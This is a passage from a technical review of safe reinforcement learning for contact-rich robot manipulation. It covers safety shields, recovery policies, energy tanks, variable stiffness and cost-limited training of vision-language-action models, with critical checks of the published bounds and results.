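Wagener and colleagues prove that the risk of the finished policy, without its shield, is at most

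backup's estimated risk + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where σ measures how far the danger estimates can err on the low side and ε is how far training falls short of the best possible result. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, a threshold of 0.08 adds 8 to a probability, so the bound gives no information. It is useful only if η and σ are close to zero.

SAILR was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, a point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but was not allowed to go more than 2.5 to either side of the centre. In the other, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah had to keep part of its body within a set range of heights. SAILR was compared with CPO, a Lagrangian method and a version of the conservative safety critic. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than these methods, and its final performance was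 comparable to CPO's.

The half-cheetah experiment also included two shields. One checked only whether the next step would leave the permitted range, and the other used MPC to plan 16 steps ahead. Policies trained with the MPC shield stayed safe after Wagener and colleagues removed it. The one-step shield prevented every violation during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe without it.

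Wagener and colleagues suspect that the one-step shield sometimes intervened too late, in states where it would block every available action. The policy then cannot avoid the penalty by choosing better at that moment, and may find it worth paying. Suppose running fast earns 1 point and leads to such a state one step later. With a penalty of 0.1 points and γ = 0.99, this is worth

1 − 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ +0.9 points,

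so training favours it. Without the shield, the same behaviour ends in a violation. A penalty above about 1.01 points would solve this example, but as with penalties for violations, a longer delay would require a larger one.

A contact shield has the same defect if it intervenes only when braking can no longer help. The policy can learn to slow down earlier only if the shield intervenes while a safe choice is still available.

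Wagener and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty. Larger penalties made the unshielded policies safer but lowered their reward. With the MPC shield, policies learned safe behaviour under any penalty above zero, while the one-step shield needed a fairly large one. Model quality also mattered. In one point-robot test, the shield's model used half the true mass, and its cost registered danger only at the moment of violation. Violations built up during training, and the policy's performance and safety deteriorated. A cost that rose gradually as the robot approached the limit made training much safer and more stable, even with the wrong mass.

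### Adding a shield after training

A policy trained without a shield has not learned to account for changes to its commands. If the policy keeps moving the robot towards a limit and the shield keeps moving it back, the robot can start to oscillate, which control engineers call chattering. In a contact task, this could cause small, rapid knocks against the part.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) demonstrated the problem on a small real drone that had to follow a path within fixed limits. A PPO policy trained without the shield, a predictive safety filter, followed the path poorly once the filter corrected its commands. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and followed the path better.

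Their training method makes three changes, which a designer can also use separately. The filter corrects every action during training. The method also subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the correction, so with a limit of 75 mm/s, a proposal of 100 mm/s receives 25 times the penalty of one of 80 mm/s. This penalty worked better in their experiments than the others they tried. Finally, the filter checks the starting position of each trial and draws a new one if it cannot find a safe plan, for example because a tool starts too close to the board to brake in time.

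Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that these changes eliminated violations during training, reduced chattering and let the policy learn from fewer trials. They warn that the policy may come to depend on the filter, but consider this harmless if the filter stays on after training.

A robot cannot always train with its shield, because some dangers appear only after the policy is finished. Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, tested this case with a simulated seven-joint arm. They trained a policy to carry a peg to the other end of a table, then added a block to the table without changing the policy. A correction layer turned each movement the policy generated into a short path that kept the arm at least 15 mm from every obstacle. The arm followed the first half of the path before the policy generated its next movement.

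| Position of the new block | Collisions without correction | Collisions with correction | Tasks completed with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the workspace | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Off to one side | 32% | 0% | 100% |

The arm always reached its target without correction, even when it hit the block. With correction, the failures came from trials in which the block stood directly in the way and the arm had trouble finding a path around it. Spalter and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

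The 2025 tests on real arms had more mixed results. Nakamura and colleagues' filter prevented most of a trained policy's spills, but Römer and colleagues' arm succeeded about half as often when corrections pushed it sideways as when they only slowed it down. A shield added after training therefore works best if it keeps the robot in situations like those the policy was trained on.

Contact makes this harder because moving the tool a few millimetres to avoid a block, which rarely matters in free space, can change the force enough to break the part. Spalter and colleagues' reaching task did not test how a trained policy copes with such changes.

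### Does the shield limit what the robot can learn?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a shield need not lower the performance a robot can reach, although engineers have often assumed it does. They treat the shield as part of the robot's environment, as in Recovery RL's relabelling, which corresponds to storing the proposed action without a penalty.

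The proof requires a perfect shield, which changes an action only if that action could take the robot out of the largest safe set. Such a shield never alters a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without it. No shielded policy can earn more than the best safe policy, because the shield allows only safe actions.

Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules also converges with such a shield active. In simulated tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the final policies performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

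The theorem applies only while the shield stays on and fixed, so it does not directly cover a barrier that updates its stiffness estimate during training. It also gives no estimate of how long training takes. An intervention penalty can still be useful in practice, as it was for PPO in the drone benchmark.

Perfect shields are hard to build for contact tasks because stiffness and friction are uncertain, and no amount of training can make up for a shield that is too cautious for the task. Wagener and colleagues give an upper bound on the reward lost to such caution. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 100. If the best policy would trigger the shield with a probability of 5 per cent, the bound on the loss is 10, plus the shortfall from imperfect training.

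There is less evidence that shields slow learning by restricting exploration. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unshielded robot may learn more about its surroundings by trying unsafe actions. In their benchmark, however, shielded policies performed better at the start of training and converged about as fast as unshielded ones, or faster. The shielded policies had fewer actions to explore and didn't use up trials on failures. Thumm and Althoff's robot arm learned to go around a person only when it trained with the shield.

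The lack of experience beyond the limit is a more serious concern for contact tasks. A robot that trains with a working 15 N shield never records what happens at 18 N. If a force sensor later drifts or the robot handles a stiffer part, it may enter states that are missing from its training data, and a safety critic trained on the same data will have had no examples of violations to learn from. Loosening the shield after training also allows forces for which the robot's value estimates are guesses. One way to provide this experience is to let the robot exceed the limit in simulation, where nothing breaks, and switch on the shield for every trial with real parts.

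## What happened when these measures were combined on contact tasks?

Most experiments have tested one measure at a time, often on tasks best done without touching anything. Four projects combined several measures on robots that had to make contact to feel their way through a maze, pick a small object out of someone's palm or wipe a whiteboard. Only some of their tests show which measure made the robot safer.

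### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

The recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues changes where the robot goes. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) also lets the policies set the arm's stiffness. The simulated arm had to push a 30 mm peg through a maze with channels 50 mm wide. The task imitates laying cables inside a wall, so the robot had no camera and found each turn by bumping into it. Three heavy balls lay in the middle of the maze, and a robot too cautious to push them could not finish.

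At each step, the policy outputs four numbers. Two move the arm's target by up to 30 mm in each horizontal direction. The other two set the stiffness of the virtual spring along the direction of motion and across it, between 300 and 1,000 N/m. This lets the robot push firmly forwards and still give way when a wall presses on its side, as it did under the trained policy. Each new target is measured from the tool's current position, so the spring's steady push straight ahead is at most 0.03 × 300 = 9 N at the softest setting and 30 N at the stiffest. Diagonal moves can exceed this because the conversion formula adds the two stiffness values, giving a stiffness of up to about 1,400 N/m.

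The reward also includes a penalty. The robot loses 250 points for a violation and earns 1,000 for reaching the exit, the same values that made rough pushing worthwhile in the earlier insertion example. Here a violation also ends the trial, so the robot can no longer earn the exit bonus.

The safety critic and the recovery policy receive only six force and torque readings. Zhang and colleagues withheld the tool's position so that these networks could not memorise where the walls were. The critic therefore cannot distinguish a wall 2 mm away from one 20 mm away, because the sensor reads about zero for both. It can only learn how risky a given move is on average. In a test with 200 random moves, the critic's risk estimate rose with the length and stiffness of the move and spiked when the contact force spiked.

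A script collected pretraining data for both networks by moving the simulated arm in random directions from six points in the maze. It recorded 40,018 transitions, of which 185 (0.5 per cent) contained a violation. The full system then trained in three runs of 1,500 trials each, alongside three reduced versions. One had variable stiffness but no recovery policy. The other two had a recovery policy but fixed stiffness, set at 300 N/m in one and 1,000 N/m in the other.

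The version with stiffness fixed at 300 N/m had the fewest violations, but it got stuck at the balls. The full system had the most successes and fewer violations than the remaining two versions. Variable stiffness without recovery came second overall, ahead of both versions with recovery and a fixed stiffness. This suggests that adjustable stiffness helped most and that the recovery policy added a smaller improvement. However, the only fixed values tested were the two ends of the stiffness range, so a fixed value of perhaps 600 N/m might have done nearly as well.

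An appendix to the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), lists a force limit of 20 N for the maze. Under that limit, the 9 N spring could not cause a violation by pushing steadily ahead, which would explain both its good record and its failure at the balls. Other settings in the appendix differ from those in the original paper, so the 20 N limit may not apply to the published runs.

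In 100 simulated tests, the finished policy reached the exit every time without a violation. On a real arm, with piles of loose bolts as obstacles in some trials, it first succeeded in 4 of 5 trials and got stuck at a turn in the other. After Zhang and colleagues retrained it in simulation with slowly varying noise on its sensor readings, it succeeded in 6 of 6. It also worked with pegs from 10 to 40 mm wide and with rearranged walls. In one new maze shape it never found the exit, though it broke no limits. Only the full system ran on the real arm, so the hardware trials don't show how much stiffness and recovery each contributed.

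### A recovery policy with almost no warning

Recovery may have added little because it started so late. SRL-VIC uses a risk discount of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.7. By the warning-time formula for Recovery RL, the robot switches to recovery when

0.65ⁿ > 0.7,

which is true only for n = 0. If a violation is certain to happen one action later, its danger value is 0.65 and the task policy stays in control. An accurate critic would therefore reject only an action that is itself about to cause the violation.

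Even this depends on which step the cost belongs to. In the published formula, the cost marks a violation in the state in which the robot chooses its action. If the formula is taken literally, an action that is certain to end in a violation scores only 0.65, and recovery never starts in time. But every training trial ends at the first violation, so the robot never chooses an action from a violating state, and the trials would give the critic no examples of violations. The cost more likely belongs to the outcome of the action. In that case, the critic can block the dangerous action itself but cannot steer the robot away any earlier. In practice, the network's errors will sometimes trigger recovery sooner than the formula predicts.

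Another experiment in Zhang's thesis suggests that timing matters a great deal. Its method, Bresa, keeps the critic and the recovery policy but runs the critic in the fast control loop. While the arm carries out a move of up to 30 mm, the critic checks each small part of the move and can interrupt it partway through. The training record then stores the part the arm completed.

In a similar maze with a 30 N limit, the thesis compared Bresa, which checked each action continuously, with a version that checked it only once, before it began. Over twelve training runs of 500 trials each, the single-check version averaged 10.5 successes and 271.1 violations per run, while Bresa averaged 81.6 successes and 165.6 violations. The combination of critic, recovery policy and variable stiffness did very badly in a task close to the one where SRL-VIC had done well. Even with continuous checks, about a third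 of the training trials ended in a violation.

Results also varied widely between runs. The three best Bresa runs averaged 236.3 successes, nearly three times the overall mean. Zhang tested the policy from the best run further, and it succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated trials with 2 violations. After longer training, it completed all 10 trials on a real arm, including some in which a person pushed the arm with a stick. This policy was the best of twelve, so a designer who trains only once should expect worse results.

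### Why changing the stiffness can add energy

Variable stiffness carries a risk that fixed stiffness does not, because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy. Suppose the virtual spring is stretched by 20 mm and the policy raises its stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m. The stored energy, ½ke² for stiffness k and stretch e, rises from 0.06 to 0.2 J even though the tool has not moved. The motors have to supply the extra 0.14 J when the spring contracts, which is enough to accelerate a 2 kg tool from rest to 0.37 m/s. If the policy repeatedly softens the spring before it stretches and stiffens it afterwards, each cycle adds energy and the arm can shake harder and harder.

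A passive controller rules out unlimited growth of this kind because it cannot deliver more energy than was stored in it or supplied to it. This is useful in contact tasks because it holds for any ordinary object, whatever its stiffness. A force barrier requires some bound on the surface's properties, whereas passivity requires only an account of the energy leaving the motors. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) also note the converse, that if a controller is not passive, some passive object will always make the robot unstable on contact.

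An energy tank is a simple way to keep this account. It is a number in the control software that starts at a chosen budget. After every control cycle, the program updates it by

E_new = E − τ·(q_new − q),

where τ is the motor torques, q is the joint angles, and the product adds up the work done at all the joints. The level falls when the motors push the arm along and rises when the arm pushes back against the motors. When the tank is empty, the controller in Zanella and colleagues' scheme sets its commands to zero. If the torque stays constant during each cycle and the position sensors sit at the motors, the sum is exact, however long the cycle lasts. The method works with any policy, including a neural network, because it looks only at torques and movements.

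Some designs also limit the power, in watts, that the robot can draw from the tank. Otherwise it could release all the stored energy at once.

### A passive robot can still press too hard

The energy limit that passivity imposes can be far too high. The experiments described below used a tank holding 6 J. If a 2 kg tool converted all of that energy into motion, it would travel at 2.4 m/s and hit the circuit board from the earlier example with about 490 N. The board tolerates 15 N, which corresponds to 0.0056 J, or about a thousandth of the energy in the tank. Zanella and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, noting that a designer can make almost any controller formally passive by putting a large amount of energy in the tank, which then has no effect on the robot until it is empty.

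A flow limit of 0.5 W gives limited protection. Power is force times speed, so the limit allows 5 N at 0.1 m/s and 50 N at 0.01 m/s. A tool accelerating freely at 0.5 W gains the board's 0.0056 J in 11 ms. If the robot squeezes a hand against a table without moving, no energy flows, so the tank level stays the same whether the force is 5 N or 200 N.

The energy accounting can also stop a robot whose contact is gentle. A robot wiping a table against 3 N of friction uses up a 6 J budget in 2 m, and then has to stop or receive a new one.

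Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend learning the policy and its energy needs together in simulation. The designer can then fill the tank with little more energy than the task normally takes. An empty tank then warns that the robot has used far more energy than it should have, perhaps because it is pushing against something unexpected.

### Energy limits in training and at run time

The 2025 follow-up to SRL-VIC, which Zhang's thesis describes in full, used the maze again to test whether energy limits should apply during training, at run time, or both. During training, they can be added to the CMDP as constraints, so that emptying the tank or exceeding the permitted flow counts as a violation. At run time, a filter can enforce them by modifying the policy's commands. Using either, both or neither gives four variants, for which Zhang claims the following properties.

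| Variant | Energy limits in training | Filter at run time | Guaranteed passive | Saves energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity-agnostic | No | No | No | No |
| Passivity-filtered | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passivity-aware | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Passivity-ensured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a new stiffness would empty the tank, the filter keeps the old one, and if energy flows out too fast, it scales down the motor torques. Energy can still leave the tank while the stiffness is constant, because the policy keeps moving the spring's target. At 1,000 N/m, moving the target 30 mm away from the tool stores another 0.45 J in the spring. Zanella and colleagues' rule of setting the command to zero is stricter, so "guaranteed" in the table may be too strong.

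The policies trained in simulation with a force limit of 40 N and ten random seeds per configuration. Force violations during training fell as the energy budget shrank, and none occurred with the flow limit. Successes also fell, most sharply with the flow limit, which made the robot change its stiffness too conservatively. Zhang then tested three policies from each configuration for 100 trials each, without the filter but under the same limits as in training.

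| Energy limits in training | Force violations | Tank violations | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not limited | 100% |
| 8 J tank | 2 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 4 J tank | 0 | 26 | 91.3% |
| 8 J tank and flow limit | 0 | 7 | 62% |

With the flow limit, more than a third of the trials ended with neither a success nor a violation. Results for these policies also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

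The next test held all policies to the same 6 J energy tank and a flow limit of 0.5 W. Without the filter, the policy trained without energy limits did worst because it constantly exceeded the flow limit. With the filter, success rates rose and violations nearly disappeared for every policy. These results support the filter, but they partly follow from the test's design. The filter enforces the same limits that the test uses to count violations, and the policy trained without energy limits had never learned to stay below 0.5 W. In the previous test, that policy had reached the exit in all 300 trials without a force violation, so the filter had no excess force to prevent there.

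Limiting energy during training had a separate benefit. When all policies ran with the filter active, the one trained without limits drained its energy tank fastest and the one trained with a 4 J tank drained it most slowly. The policy trained with an 8 J tank used less energy than the unconstrained one and was slightly faster on average, but the more tightly constrained policies took longer.

Each of the four policies made three attempts on a real arm. The one trained without energy limits failed once, by pressing too hard at a turn, while the other three succeeded every time. According to the thesis text, the filter kept this policy passive, but a figure caption labels the same failure non-passive. If the text is right, the robot exceeded its force limit while staying within its energy limits, which shows that passivity doesn't guarantee safety. One failure in three attempts is too little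 evidence that training with energy limits made the other policies gentler.

### Taking a screw from a person's palm

In the ContactRL project, Mulkana and colleagues worked on a task in which the robot has to touch a person. A small arm picks screws and other small objects out of an open hand, and the contact force must stay below 50 N, which they treat as the threshold of discomfort. They combined a force term in the reward with an energy shield added after training.

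The robot earns 500 points for reaching the object and loses points for its distance from the hand along the way. On contact, it also receives a safety reward. The paper gives one formula for forces below the limit and another for forces above it, but both simplify to

50 − F,

with the force F in newtons. The reward therefore has no step or bend at the limit, and going from 50 to 51 N costs no more than going from 10 to 11 N. With the final weights, which double this term, an 80 N contact still earns 440 points in total. The reward favours a soft touch, but it doesn't treat 50 N as a boundary.

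Two further terms shape the approach. According to the text, one discourages abrupt changes between steps, but the formula as printed rewards them. The other encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it. Mulkana and colleagues added the terms one at a time and tested each version in 1,000 simulated trials.

With the reaching reward alone, 52 per cent of trials exceeded 50 N. Adding the force term cut this to 13 per cent, with the same completion time. The complete reward cut it to 0.2 per cent, with a median peak force below 10 N. Penalising abrupt changes was not enough, because the robot still arrived too fast until another term shortened its steps near the hand. The complete reward also doubled the weight on force, so all three changes contributed to the drop from 13 to 0.2 per cent.

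The paper also compares ContactRL with two CMDP methods.

| Method | Success | Trials over 50 N | Reported violation rate | Mean force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 1 | 0.20% | 9.9 N | 0.50 s |
| CPO | 33.33% | 7 | 2.41% | 6.1 N | 0.35 s |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1 | 0.20% | 14.8 N | 1.08 s |

ContactRL was as safe as the Lagrangian method and completed far more handovers, so the shaped reward improved performance more than safety. CPO had the lowest mean force but the most violations. Its forces had a standard deviation of 44 N, so again some blows were hard despite the low average.

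Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The success rate is 87.7 per cent in the abstract but 87.17 per cent in the results. The paper also reports one violation in 1,000 trials as 0.2 per cent and seven as 2.41 per cent, when the correct rates are 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. A different number of trials would not explain both reported rates, because the first would require 500 trials and the second about 290. These errors do not change the ranking, but the violation rates are less precise than they look.

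### What a limit of 0.30 J guarantees

These simulated results do not include the shield, which acts only when the trained policy runs. The shield caps the kinetic energy of the tool at 0.30 J. With the assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg, this allows a speed of up to 0.80 m/s. The shield scales down any faster command without changing its direction. Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy cap also limits the contact force to 50 N.

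This is true only if the contact is soft enough. Without damping, a tool that brings energy E to a fixed surface of stiffness k reaches a peak force of √(2Ek), so the force stays below 50 N only if

k < 50²/(2 × 0.30) ≈ 4,200 N/m.

At that stiffness, the hand compresses by 12 mm. Standard tests for industrial robots represent the hand with a spring 18 times as stiff (75,000 N/m). With that spring, an impact of 0.30 J produces 212 N if the hand cannot move, more than the 140 N that the specification allows for a clamped hand. If the hand weighs 0.5 kg, as in the simulation, and can recoil freely, the peak force is still about 125 N. The shield guarantees a speed limit if the arm follows its commands, but that speed limit does not guarantee that the force stays within 50 N.

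The effective mass of the arm and gripper is also uncertain. If it were 2 kg, as in the earlier examples, their kinetic energy at the same 0.80 m/s would be 0.65 J. The shield also does not limit a sustained squeeze.

The tests with people nevertheless went well. Twelve participants each offered five objects in two hand positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The normal force on the palm stayed below 10 N in all trials, below 7 N in 95 per cent of them and below 3 N in most. Forces were highest with a cylinder and a screw and lowest with a cube. The degrees of freedom in the statistical analysis of these differences correspond to eight participants rather than twelve, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

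These low forces suggest that the shield's limit played little part at the moment of contact. Even on a fixed surface with a stiffness of only 4,200 N/m, a peak force of 10 N takes just 0.012 J, or 4 per cent of the permitted energy. The robot probably arrived much more slowly than the shield required, as it had learned to do from the reward. The participants also helped. Mulkana and colleagues had told them to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup, which made up for the arm's inaccuracy. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, only half ended within 1 cm of the target, which the paper attributes partly to the shield suppressing small corrections.

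All 360 handovers used the shield, so they cannot show how much it contributed. They are evidence that the combined measures, together with people's own care, made the handovers gentle. In simulation, adding random variation to the policy's actions caused jitter and late bursts of speed, which the shield and a smoothing filter removed. The shield is therefore best understood as protection against an occasional bad command.

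### Collisions along the arm

All the force limits so far apply to the tool, but a robot can also hit somebody with its elbow. Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, address both tool forces and collisions elsewhere on the arm. Their robot wipes ink off a whiteboard. A policy trained in simulation uses camera images to set the tool's target, stiffness and damping 60 times a second. A 1,000 Hz controller converts these settings into motor torques and checks for collisions.

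The arm has no touch sensors along its links, so the controller detects contact from the arm's momentum. It calculates how the momentum should change given the motor torques and gravity, and treats any difference from the actual change as an outside force. A sensor at the wrist measures the force from wiping, which the controller subtracts. If the remaining torque at any joint exceeds 1.5 Nm, the controller registers contact with the arm.

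The controller then uses the arm's spare joint. Because the arm has seven joints, the elbow can swing while the tool stays in place. Normally a weak spring holds the elbow in a preferred posture. During a collision, the controller removes the part of this spring that pushes towards the obstacle, so the elbow gives way. It also adds a correction at the tool to keep the collision from pushing the wiping off course.

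To provoke an accident, Zhu and colleagues placed a piece of black foam, which the policy had never seen, on the whiteboard. The policy mistakenly moved the arm right, into a plastic water bottle that someone was holding. The arm did not damage the bottle, but an otherwise identical controller without the collision response visibly crushed it. A force gauge in the same place recorded about a third as much force with the collision response as without it. When a person pushed the arm during wiping, the tool strayed less than 1 cm with the collision response and up to 4 cm without it.

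The force at the tool peaked at about 5 N with either controller, far below the 40 N limit, so the collision response made no difference to ordinary wiping. Variable impedance control kept the force low there. For collisions at the elbow, the evidence clearly favours the fast controller, because both robots ran the same wrong policy. However, the paper shows this in only a handful of staged collisions and gives no upper bound on the force.

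Collision detection is fairly slow with the settings Zhu and colleagues use, although they describe it as immediate. To avoid false alarms and jitter, they make the torque estimate follow the true torque with a time constant of about 0.67 seconds. If a collision suddenly puts 10 Nm on a joint, the estimate takes about 110 ms to pass the 1.5 Nm threshold, and at 5 Nm it takes about 240 ms. The impact of the 2 kg tool in the earlier example peaks after 16 ms. The collision response therefore comes too late to soften the initial impact, though it can relieve a lasting push against the arm.

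It also yields only where the arm has spare freedom of movement. If an obstacle blocks the tool's path, swinging the elbow doesn't help, and the correction that keeps the wiping on course makes the arm push harder against the obstacle.

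## Can the same measures protect robots run by large pretrained models?

Most of the policies described so far learned a single task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a much larger neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. The trained model can follow many instructions, but small errors add up and take the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. According to *Imagine-RL* (2026), this is why developers now refine VLA models with reinforcement learning, which lets the models learn from their own successes and failures.

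This brings back the dangers of trial and error. Cost limits and shields carry over fairly well when the danger is a collision with the table or an obstacle, but much less well when the robot has to touch something and might press too hard.

### Images, chunks and slow decisions

*Imagine-RL* notes that most VLA models rely on vision, so they detect resistance, slipping and jamming only indirectly. For example, a plug resting on the rim of a socket looks much the same whether the robot presses with 2 N or 20 N. Latent safety filters that learn to recognise danger from images have the same weakness. Many VLA models also output only positions or movements, and the controller that executes these commands keeps pushing towards the target when something is in the way.

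Large models are slow, so they often plan a chunk of several actions at once. One robot described below used chunks of 32 actions at 15 actions a second. If it carried out a whole chunk before using a new image, it would act on an old one for up to 2.1 seconds. In that time, the 2 kg tool from the earlier examples would travel 213 mm. Many systems replan sooner, but they are still too slow to react to an impact, as are the smaller policies.

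Action chunks let a shield check the planned motion in advance. But a chunk of positions doesn't specify forces, so the shield still needs a contact model to predict them.

### Training with a cost limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied Lagrangian training to a VLA model that controls a mobile robot with an arm. In simulated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It incurred a cost of 1 for each of five kinds of unsafe event:

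- colliding in a narrow corner
- hitting an obstacle it had seen earlier but could no longer see
- disturbing fragile objects near the one it was handling
- making an unstable object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stove

The comparison included FLaRe, which refines the same starting model for task success alone, and a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for unsafe events. The table shows success rates and the average number of unsafe events per trial.

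| Training | Find an object | Pick it up | Find it and pick it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 events | 91.2%, 7.1 events | 60.5%, 43.4 events |
| Fixed penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 events | 91.8%, 7.5 events | 45.0%, 18.2 events |
| Cost limit (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, 1.9 events | 92.8%, 0.4 events | 63.7%, 8.1 events |

Across the three tasks, the cost limit reduced unsafe events by 84 per cent and slightly raised the success rate. When the researchers made the task practically impossible, the SafeVLA policy averaged 2.2 unsafe events, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, because the SafeVLA policy tended to stop moving when it found no solution.

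The remaining eight events per trial on the hardest task are within the limit, which the researchers set at 20 per cent of FLaRe's cost of 43.4, or 8.7. Meeting a limit defined this way requires a large improvement over an unsafe robot, but it doesn't make the robot safe in absolute terms.

None of the five costs measures contact force. The test for unstable objects applies a 0.2 N push, but only to find out which objects would move. A robot could press on a sturdy table in full view with 200 N and incur no cost. The policy also has no direct control over force. It chooses from 20 actions, such as moving the arm by 2 or 10 cm, so at best it could learn to press more gently by taking shorter steps.

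When the researchers trained SafeVLA's object-finding policy with the same algorithm but in simple rooms without the special hazards, unsafe events rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per trial. A simulator for contact tasks such as insertion would similarly have to include jams, misaligned parts and stiff surfaces. The researchers also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no count of unsafe events for those runs.

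*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the running trade-off between reward and cost with a learned reachability value. Training improves only task performance where this value indicates that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere. The finished robot runs without a shield. Across five navigation, fetching and reaching environments, the method reduced safety costs by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

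ShieldVLA gets its safety margin from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images but does not control a robot. In the navigation tasks, the model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. These scores suit a robot that should avoid contact, but for an insertion they would count the necessary touch as dangerous and could not distinguish a light touch from a hard one.

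*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the constrained training into a learned video model that predicts future camera images and safety costs. This avoids many trials on the real robot, but the safety costs are again based on images.

### A shield around the pretrained model

A policy trained with cost limits can still choose a dangerous action once it is in use. *VLSA* (2025) therefore argues for a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints without retraining the model. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, built such a layer with ATACOM. This method converts each command into a movement that keeps the robot within the permitted region, and brings the robot back if a disturbance pushes it out.

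The first experiments used Octo, a pretrained model, to play air hockey. Adapting it with safe demonstrations was not enough to make the policy safe. The robot stayed within its limits with the layer, but without it the robot violated them heavily, and the violations grew with further training.

An extended paper, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), tested the layer on a real arm controlled by the VLA model π0. The researchers trained π0 on about 300 demonstrations of picking objects up and putting them in a box. The layer, which was not trained, enforced joint limits, the edges of the workspace and a minimum distance from obstacles. It checked this distance by representing obstacles as boxes and covering critical parts of the arm with virtual spheres. The model ran at 15 Hz and the layer at 60 Hz.

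Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every trial stayed within the limits, and success rates were similar on average. Success rose on the easiest task, because the gripper no longer hit the table and lined up better with the fruit, but fell noticeably on the task with the most obstacles. Average completion time rose from 23 to 25 seconds.

Tölle and colleagues did not measure contact force, so their results do not show how far force violations fell. The guarantee also holds only if the constraints are known and the measurements are correct. In the experiments, people drew the obstacle boxes by hand from image segmentation and depth data, partly to make the boxes reliable.

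For an insertion, the gripper has to enter the box around the socket. If the designer removes that box, the layer no longer limits how hard the robot presses there. A position limit on the surface itself could replace the box, but it would have to be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre. Boxes meant to keep an arm away from cans and cartons are far too coarse for this.

### Letting a language model choose the stiffness

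Two related projects change how the robot responds to contact. The first, *OmniVIC* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the movements to π0 and uses a vision-language model to choose the arm's stiffness and damping. The vision-language model receives the instruction, the robot's speed, the measured force and the phase of the task, such as approach or contact. It also receives up to five similar examples from a memory of earlier successful steps. This memory grows with use, but neither model's weights change during the task.

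In simulation, success rose from 27.0 to 61.4 per cent over ten tasks with 50 trials each. A trial failed if the force exceeded 30 N for three steps in a row, while shorter periods above that limit did not count. The limit was used for scoring, and the published control law contains no matching cap on force. The paper reports fewer force violations but does not count them separately from other failures, so the rise in success does not show how much they fell. Eight of the ten tasks consisted mainly of picking something up and putting it down, which this report does not define as contact-rich.

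The comparison has another weakness. The paper gives the original controller's stiffness as 150 N/m. A spring that soft would press with 30 N only if its target were 200 mm inside the object, so steady pushing is unlikely to have caused most violations. Either impacts caused them, or the published value is a controller gain rather than a true stiffness, in which case the comparison doesn't show how soft the original controller was.

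The hardware test is closer to a real contact task. The arm was told to close a drawer gently and succeeded in all five trials without a force violation. With its stiffness fixed at 1,000 N/m, it pushed too hard, and at 300 N/m it could not overcome the friction. This supports adjusting the stiffness, although a constant value between the two might also have worked.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, added an explicit reaction to force. The vision-language model updates the stiffness about once a second, and the VLA model sends movements about three times a second. A controller running at 1,000 Hz then uses

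stiffness = value from the language model × α,

where α lies between 0.2 and 1 and falls when the measured force exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this range by experience.

This reaction does not depend on the slow models, but it doesn't cap the force. At the lowest α, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m becomes 200 N/m. If the target lies 100 mm inside an object, the spring force falls from 100 to 20 N, but at 200 mm it is still 40 N. Keeping the force below 30 N would require limits on both the spring force and the approach speed.

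In simulations of eight tasks with three VLA models, average success under the 30 N rule rose from 9.86 to 17.29 per cent. Results improved on most tasks, but more than four in five trials still failed. As with OmniVIC, the paper reports fewer violations but gives no count. On a real arm, forces stayed within the limit while the robot pushed a 3 kg box and wiped a whiteboard, but the paper does not state the number of trials.

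### How many newtons is "gently"?

In their contact-task survey, Zhang and colleagues propose turning spoken rules, such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable", into constraints for a shield. That rule includes a force limit, but the robot still has to recognise the cable and know when it is touching it. An instruction such as "press gently" leaves the force unspecified, and the right value depends on the part, the tool and the purpose.

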